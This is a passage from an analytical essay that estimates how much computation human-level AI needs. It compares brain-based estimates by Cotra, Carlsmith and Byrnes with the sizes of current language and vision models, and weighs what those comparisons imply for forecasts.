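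In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said her model's estimate of training computation spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Reducing the core share from 1 to 0.01 changes the neural-network anchor by at most four orders of magnitude.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her main reasons were that a somewhat less capable AI could still be transformative, for instance by automating AI research, and that training on short examples looked more promising than it had in 2020. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, built a larger model based on hers. He guessed that training an AI to do any mental work would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. In his model, AI could speed up research before it could do all of it, and an AI that could do only the easiest fifth of mental work would need far less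 training. This approach subtracts tasks instead of brain tissue. It seems better for desk work, since economists can list the tasks in a job more easily than anatomists can identify the neurons involved.

### Byrnes's gaming PC

Byrnes reached a much lower figure for running an AI. In 2023 he gave 75% odds that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, the best consumer graphics card of the time, could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as John von Neumann. He assumed that people had already spent about three years making such an AI efficient after working out how to build it. He didn't forecast when they would work that out.

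His starting point was the top of Carlsmith's range, and he made or suggested five reductions.

| Reduction | Factor | Depends on leaving out brain tissue? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer spikes through synapses: at most 10^14 a second, not 10^15 | 10 | No |
| One operation per spike, not up to 100 | 100 | No |
| Running the brain's algorithms directly instead of simulating its neurons | perhaps 100 | No |
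| Leaving out smell and other processing an AI doesn't need | about 2 | Yes |
| A design better suited to science than the brain's | more than 2 | No |

The first two bring the estimate down from 10^17 to 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the 8 × 10^13 that the card can do. Byrnes thought that 10^15 synapses was too high because it applies the number of connections of large cortical neurons to the whole brain. For the operations per spike, he relied partly on a theory in which a cortical neuron mostly does simple logic, such as "if this and that, then fire".

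He didn't formally subtract the other three, but they are why he called 10^14 a very conservative limit. Applying just the factors of 100 and 2 would lower it to 5 × 10^11. He acknowledged that he gave no justification for the factor of 100. His reasoning was like Carlsmith's point that a laptop takes thousands of times as long to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it does to multiply them directly.

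Only a factor of two in Byrnes's case, out of several hundred thousand, depends on the core share. He also thinks the cerebellum mostly compensates for slow nerve signals, so a computer wouldn't need one, but leaving it out barely changes an estimate based on synapses. If he is wrong about all of this and an AI needs a counterpart to every part of the brain, his case loses only that factor of two. His conclusion that a gaming PC might match a brain is therefore poor evidence for a small core, though people could easily read it as good evidence.

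His case is weaker on memory. He estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge that language models also hold, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He put that knowledge at 10^10 bits and multiplied by ten for the whole cortex. The card can read its memory at 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read that much information a hundred times a second.

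In 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone might take 3 gigabytes, and Peek could also recall material that is harder to compress, such as phone books. Byrnes also acknowledged that he had confused the useful information in a brain with its capacity to store information. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of ideas that are probably false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. He kept his headline odds because he had already allowed for errors of this size and thought an AI would rarely need the spare capacity when it wasn't learning.

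The correction to the storage figure may matter more than he thought, because the card has only 24 gigabytes of its own memory. 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit, and reading the rest from the computer's main memory is much slower. His best answer is that people don't search everything they know every time they have a thought. Someone may need a hint before a painting reminds them of an old drawing, which suggests that most of what a brain stores is inactive at any moment.

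Cannell objected that graphics cards are bad at running networks wired like the brain's. Each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, but a card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers. Using such blocks to run the brain's network would mean computing with a lot of zeros, and Cannell estimated that this would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Even without the zeros, he estimated that reading the strengths of 10^14 synapses fast enough would take about a hundred cards. Byrnes replied to similar objections that an AI doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring, because a program can do in one step what the brain needs a hundred neurons for. Neither position depends much on the core share. By Cannell's figures, leaving out half the brain would still require about fifty cards.

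### Copying a particular brain

In whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software, a designer can't simply delete a region such as the visual cortex, because other regions depend on its signals. A copy without that region would behave like a person with a large brain injury.

The designer could replace the region with something that sends the same signals but needs less computation. That is plausible for the eye, since programs can already predict much of what the retina sends to the brain. It is much harder for the visual cortex, which exchanges signals with many other regions. The replacement would have to reproduce the cortex's responses to everything those regions send, including when the person imagines a scene or reads a word. The reduction in computation depends on how much the replacement needs, and the region's share of the brain sets only an upper limit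 on that reduction.

The hardware requirement is also larger to begin with. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, participants mostly expected to need a level of detail between networks of spiking neurons and the metabolome, the full set of chemicals in a cell's metabolism. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap puts these levels at 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample. He also thinks the lower figure doesn't fit the roadmap's usual method, which would give 10^19 (10^15 parts × 10 operations × 1,000 steps a second). Henry Markram, who led a large European brain simulation project, has estimated that a simulation at the level of molecules would need 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

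A recent model of a fruit fly's brain shows how far emulation has come and why the senses are hard to leave out. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model in 2024, with more than 125,000 simple spiking neurons wired according to a map of a real fly's connections. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. The model had no mouth or taste organs, so the researchers had to supply the signals those would have sent. This was easy for one taste, but it would be harder for a fly that moves around, because its mixture of signals changes constantly with what it does.

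In 2025 another team simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation ran without detailed sensory input, so it can't show whether such a cortex would behave like a mouse's.

Computing power may not be the main obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop could run 302 simple model neurons, but when Carlsmith wrote his report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

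### What a wrong share does to costs and dates

For an AI that doesn't have to copy anyone, the computation needed to run it is proportional to the core share. The computation needed to train it can fall faster as that share shrinks, because training computation is roughly the computation per example multiplied by the number of examples. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the most from a fixed amount of computing if they increase a language model's size and its training data in equal proportion. If the same rule holds here, a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the data, and training it takes a hundredth of the computation.

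If transformative AI arrives once developers can afford a certain amount of training computation, reducing that amount brings the arrival date forward. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, reducing the requirement by a factor of S brings the date forward by log S ÷ log 5 years, or about 1.4 years for a factor of ten.

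| Core share | Running cost, if a whole brain does 10^15 FLOP/s | Years earlier, if training cost falls in proportion | Years earlier, if it falls with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 × 10^14 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10^14 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 10^13 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

These gains depend on how fast computing grows. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, for example because money or electricity ran short, a share of 0.1 would bring the date forward by 3.3 years, or by 6.6 years if the share is squared.

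Squaring the share probably overstates the saving, so the squared column is better read as an upper limit. DeepMind's rule describes how best to use a given amount of computing power on one kind of model. It doesn't show that an AI without eyes has less to learn about law or chemistry. If the core needs the same number of examples however much sensory tissue surrounds it, the saving is only proportional to the share. The saving could be even smaller if Cannell is right that the brain is so large because it has to learn from little experience, since a smaller network might then need more examples to become as capable.

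Carlsmith's range for the whole brain covers four orders of magnitude, which amounts to 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth, or 11.4 years if the compute needed scales with the square of the brain estimate. Suppose the core share could be anything from 0.01 to 0.5, a range of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the two uncertainties are independent, their combined width is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 4.3 orders of magnitude. Not knowing the share therefore adds very little to the uncertainty about dates.

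The share does matter in the middle of the forecast. The geometric midpoint of that range is a share of about 7%. A forecaster who switched from the whole brain to 7% would lower every estimate about fourteenfold, and the middle date would come 1.6 years earlier, or up to 3.3 years earlier if the share is squared. Switching to a share of a half would move the date by less than a year.

The share also matters for whether an AI fits on particular hardware. An RTX 4090 does 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If the whole brain needs less than that, the card is fast enough without subtracting anything. If the brain needs more than 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the card is too slow even for a core that is 1% of the brain. Between those two figures, which span half of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale, the answer depends on the share. If the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, one card is fast enough for a core of up to 8%, and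 a core of 50% would need about six cards.

Once a human-level AI exists, its developers will know how much computing power it needs without estimating it from the brain. Until then, the share of the brain left after subtracting input and output affects forecasts of how many copies the world's computers could run. If that share is a tenth, those computers could run ten times as many copies as if the whole brain were needed, whatever the brain's total computing power.

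## What AI systems without bodies show

Language models offer another test of the claim that thinking needs little hardware. They have no bodies to control, they already do a good deal of desk work, and some developers publish their models' sizes. If a model could do a person's desk work with a hundredth of a brain's computing power, the thinking part of the brain might account for only about a hundredth of that power. But that part could also be much larger, if it is less efficient than the model.

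### Turing's billion bits

Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer with 10^9 bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would correctly pick out the person no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen instructed some of the language models to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and used slang.

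| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without it | 21% |

OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5, but LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 3.2 × 10^12 bits, more than 3,000 times Turing's figure.

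That is only an upper bound on the storage the game requires. Jones and Bergen chose the models that had done best in a pilot study, without looking for the smallest one that could win. LLaMa also stores chemistry, programming and several languages, which matter little in five minutes of small talk. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The model also may not use all the space it takes up. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in experiments that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would be 8 × 10^11 bits for LLaMa.

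ELIZA's result suggests that the memory needed to pass Turing's test could be far lower. Interrogators judged it human in 23% of its games overall and 27% of those with participants recruited online, not far short of Turing's 30%, although the computers of its day had only a few million bits of main memory. Some judged it human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. So Turing may well have been right that 10^9 bits is enough for his five-minute test, but mainly because the test is easier than he thought. That much memory may not be enough for a task such as drafting a contract.

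### What a large model needs to run

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the network does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter it uses. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which don't use most of their parameters for any given token, so the computation needed to run them depends on the number of parameters they do use.

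Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, is a recent example. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, which reprints the company's announcement, gives it 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. At two operations per active parameter, Ergo needs 1.1 × 10^11 operations per token, or 5.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* give the sizes of two other models from the same autumn.

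| Model | All parameters | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4 × 10^13 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5 × 10^12 |
| Ergo (2026) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.5 × 10^12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 10^13 |

These figures exclude the computation for attention to earlier text, which is small in a short conversation. Based on LLaMa's published dimensions, including it more than doubles the total when the input is 128,000 tokens long.

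Fifty tokens a second is faster than people talk, which leaves room for the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates that people converse at 100 to 300 words a minute, or 3 to 10 tokens a second at two tokens per word. At that speed, Ergo would need about 10^12 FLOP/s or less. Amazon's own servers run Ergo at over 400 tokens a second, which takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

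Ergo's 5.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s is just below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a whole brain and about half a per cent of his best guess, 10^15. It is tempting to conclude that the core is half a per cent of the brain. But the comparison involves three unknowns:

computation of the model = whole brain × share of the brain that does the same work × operations the model needs for each one the tissue does

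A core of half a per cent fits the compute used to run a language model if the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and the model is exactly as efficient as the tissue. The broad core on Van Essen's map, 51% of the cortex, fits equally well if the model needs only about one operation for every ninety in the tissue. It also fits if the model and the tissue are equally efficient and the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s, because 51% of that is 5.1 × 10^12. We therefore can't tell from a language model's compute whether the core is tiny or large.

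Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. Ergo's smallest published file is 626 gigabytes, or 5 × 10^12 bits. The RTX 4090 in Byrnes's gaming PC is more than ten times as fast as it needs to be to run Ergo at 50 tokens a second, but the file is 26 times as large as the card's own memory.

None of this arithmetic is possible for the leading closed models, because their developers don't publish the models' sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from the number of obscure facts a model can recall. For four versions of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, the estimates run from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. Even a perfect estimate would give only the total number of parameters, while the computation needed to run a model depends on the number of active ones.

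Open models are a reasonable substitute for closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that they trail closed models by about four months. Shivam's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026) reports that Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, beat GPT-5.5 on Amazon's internal software test but did worse than the newer GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

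### The part of a model that sees

Some models accept pictures as well as text, so they too have a share devoted to input. Most of them use a vision encoder, a smaller network that cuts a picture into patches and turns them into tokens for the main network to process alongside words. The encoder looks like a counterpart to the visual cortex. Developers often publish its size, as in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. The technical reports *Ministral 3* (2026) and *GroundAnything* (2026) describe smaller models.

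| Model | Vision encoder | All parameters | Encoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.4 billion | 2,800 billion | 0.014% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.5 billion | 675 billion | 0.4% |
| Ministral 3, largest version | 0.4 billion | 14 billion | 3% |
| GroundAnything | 0.4 billion | 4.8 billion | 8% |

These shares mostly reflect the size of the main network, so comparing them with the 27% of human cortex that vision takes up on Van Essen's map gives only weak evidence that machines need little hardware to see. Kimi K3 and GroundAnything use the same encoder design, with 401 million parameters in each, but the encoder's share of the model differs by a factor of almost 600. The share also depends on whether all parameters are counted or only those in use at a time. Mistral Large 3 uses only 41 billion parameters at a time, and its encoder makes up 6% of those.

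The main network also does much of the visual processing. GroundAnything's encoder processes up to 4,096 patches per picture and merges them in groups of four, so the main network receives up to 1,024 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each patch or token, a picture of the maximum size takes about 3 × 10^12 operations in the encoder and about 8 × 10^12 in the main network. If Kimi K3 turned a picture into the same number of tokens, its main network would do about 2 × 10^14 operations, about 65 times as many as its encoder.

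Enlarging the encoder seems to help only a little. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared three sizes of one encoder design. The version with 119 million parameters gave an overall score of 53.4 on a set of visual tests, and those with 212 million and 475 million both gave 55.8. All three learned from the same images, which may have limited the largest.

Some models have no vision encoder. Fuyu-8B, which Adept released in 2023, feeds patches of the picture almost directly into the main network. It can answer questions about photographs, and the same parameters interpret the photograph and write the answer. Counting only vision encoders would wrongly put the share of its parameters used for vision at zero.

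Even to handle text, a language model needs an input table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In the smallest Ministral 3 model, this table has about 131,000 entries of 3,072 numbers each. That is about 400 million parameters, as many as the model's vision encoder has. The developers used the same table for reading and writing tokens so that such tables wouldn't dominate the parameter count.

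Input/output is hard to separate from the core even in a machine whose every connection we can inspect. A better test would be to train models of many sizes, with and without images in their training data, and measure how much larger a model has to be to handle images in addition to text without getting worse at desk work. This would show how much extra hardware vision needs, which is what a forecaster wants to know, without anyone having to label each parameter as input/output or core.

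### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this difference to natural selection, which has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving in animals but far less time to perfect abstract reasoning.

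Epoch AI considers this explanation incomplete, because communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. It argues instead that evolution heavily optimised a skill only if it is old and being better at it greatly helped an animal to survive and reproduce. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication was of limited use to an animal whose companions were bad at it, and reasoning beyond a chimpanzee's level is too new.

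The genome is far too small to specify the strength of 10^14 synapses, so Epoch AI argues that the optimisation could only have changed the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts. The rest has to come from learning. Current AI systems already use at least as much computing as a brain and much more data. Epoch AI concludes that if they still perceive and move worse than people, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

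If so, estimates that scale up from vision overstate the hardware a machine needs for reasoning, which could take little compute even if it takes up half the brain. The paradox therefore supports low hardware estimates for desk work, but it is not evidence that the brain's reasoning core is small.

This account is in some tension with the finding that blind people's visual cortex responds to language. If the same tissue can learn either task, it is less clear how vision could have much better algorithms than reasoning does. Perhaps vision's advantages lie in the eyes, the early wiring and the instincts that direct a baby's attention.

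Epoch AI predicted that AI would automate mathematics, programming and parts of management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Progress in mathematics fits that prediction. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Later models have gone well beyond competition problems.

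Using a computer through its screen is an intermediate case, because it requires some vision and some control of a pointer. When the benchmark OSWorld appeared in 2024, people completed 72% of its tasks and the best model 12%. By early 2026 Anthropic was reporting a score close to the human one. A model can do many of the tasks with typed commands, so the score overstates how well models see and click. But models have become much better at answering questions about pictures, and they no longer seem to be bad at seeing, at least in still images. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, all 20 models tested in early 2025 scored zero. Kimi K3.1 Pro gets 63%, according to its developer's figures in Metro Libre.

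Moving in the physical world has been harder. In 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge asked teams to train a simulated robot to do 50 household tasks, many of them several minutes long. The winning entry scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks. Some real robots did better at a narrower range of chores. Robots running a model from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data, though they still made mistakes.

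A shortage of data is a more likely obstacle for robots than a shortage of hardware. Robot developers had enough hardware to run their models. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of LLaMa's 405 billion, and takes under a tenth of a second on an RTX 4090 to plan up to a second of motion. But π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robots at work, while LLaMa learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which would take some 400 million hours to read at ten tokens a second. The present results therefore don't show whether movement needs more hardware than thought. With as much experience as LLaMa, a small network might control a robot very well, or robots might still turn out to need large networks.

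### A core without the facts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks a capable model could be far smaller than today's large ones. In June 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for ability. It would recognise the name of William the Conqueror but look up the date of his death. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that year, Karpathy guessed that a billion parameters might be enough, and Patel wondered why the core would need even that many. Karpathy argued that today's models are so large partly because they train on internet text that is mostly rubbish and use much of their capacity to memorise it.

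A billion parameters at 8 bits each take up 8 × 10^9 bits, only eight times Turing's figure. At 50 tokens a second, the model would use 10^11 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

Karpathy leaves most memory out of the core, although the core share normally includes it. Removing that memory probably wouldn't make the brain much smaller. Byrnes guessed that the kind of knowledge language models hold takes up about a tenth of the cortex.

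There is good evidence that a language model can be good at reasoning but poor at recalling facts. Microsoft's phi-4, from late 2024, has 14 billion parameters. It beat GPT-4o, which is presumably much larger, by 80% to 75% on a test of competition mathematics, but correctly answered only 3% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA, against GPT-4o's 39%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also suggests that reasoning can't make up for missing facts. When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before answering, its score rose only from 51% to 57%, and the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 was smaller still.

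VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Weibo released in November 2025, has 1.5 billion parameters, close to the size Karpathy had in mind. It scored 74% on a 2025 American mathematics competition, slightly more than DeepSeek R1, a model over 400 times as large released early that year. This is the most striking result in favour of a small core, but VibeThinker scored 47% on graduate-level science questions, against 72% for R1.

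The science scores suggest the main difficulty with the proposal, which is that some of what looks like encyclopedic knowledge may be part of reasoning, at least in law, medicine and most of the sciences. A competition problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it. But a lawyer drafting a contract has to know which clauses courts have refused to enforce, or it won't occur to them to look anything up. A model without that knowledge may not notice that something is missing.

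Looking things up also takes computing. A model with a billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^13 operations to read a document of 10,000 tokens, as many as Ergo needs to write about 180 tokens from memory. A cognitive core would always save memory, but how much computing it saved would depend on how often it had to look things up.

Small models may also depend on larger ones for their abilities. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text generated by GPT-4o and other language models. If a small model can only reach this level by learning from a large one, the cognitive core would need little hardware to run, but its developers would still need the hardware for the large model first.

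### Better methods, borrowed senses and uneven abilities

The computing a model needs depends heavily on when it was built. Amazon estimates that Ergo's base model needs about a twentieth of the training computation that Kimi K2's base model, from 2025, would need to predict code equally well, and about a sixth as much for ordinary documents. Ergo also uses about a seventh as much computing per token as LLaMa and is much better at programming. Human brains did not change over those two years, but anyone who had used the ratio of a model's computing to the brain's as the core share would have seen their estimate fall sevenfold.

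Language models also rely on people for much of their sensing. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of a driver who turns a corner and notices an odd rumble from the front right wheel. The driver has to pick the sound out from the traffic, the weather and the car's usual noises, realise that it matters, and put it into words before a language model can suggest causes and the likely cost of a repair. If some of that work counts as thinking, a measure of the computing power needed to run the model leaves it out.

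Training also draws on human perception. When people write that a glass broke because it fell off a table, they have already used their visual cortex to understand what happened. A model that learns from billions of such sentences benefits from that work without needing a visual cortex. Training LLaMa took about 4 × 10^25 operations, some 40 times Cotra's lifetime anchor. Developers can often make a small model more capable by training it for longer, so a model may need little computation to run partly because its training used a lot.

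Models and people are good at different things, so no single model matches a person's desk work. Epoch AI notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do. But a person who spends a month in a new job remembers most of what matters and gets better at the job. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so to remember new things it depends on notes and the text that fits in its input.

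Carlsmith's estimate for the brain includes computation for learning, but the figures for running Ergo and the other models don't. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as processing it, so if Ergo were trained on every token it read or wrote, it would need about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s instead of 5.5 × 10^12. It might still not learn as a person does, because further training on a narrow task tends to make a model lose some of what it had learned.
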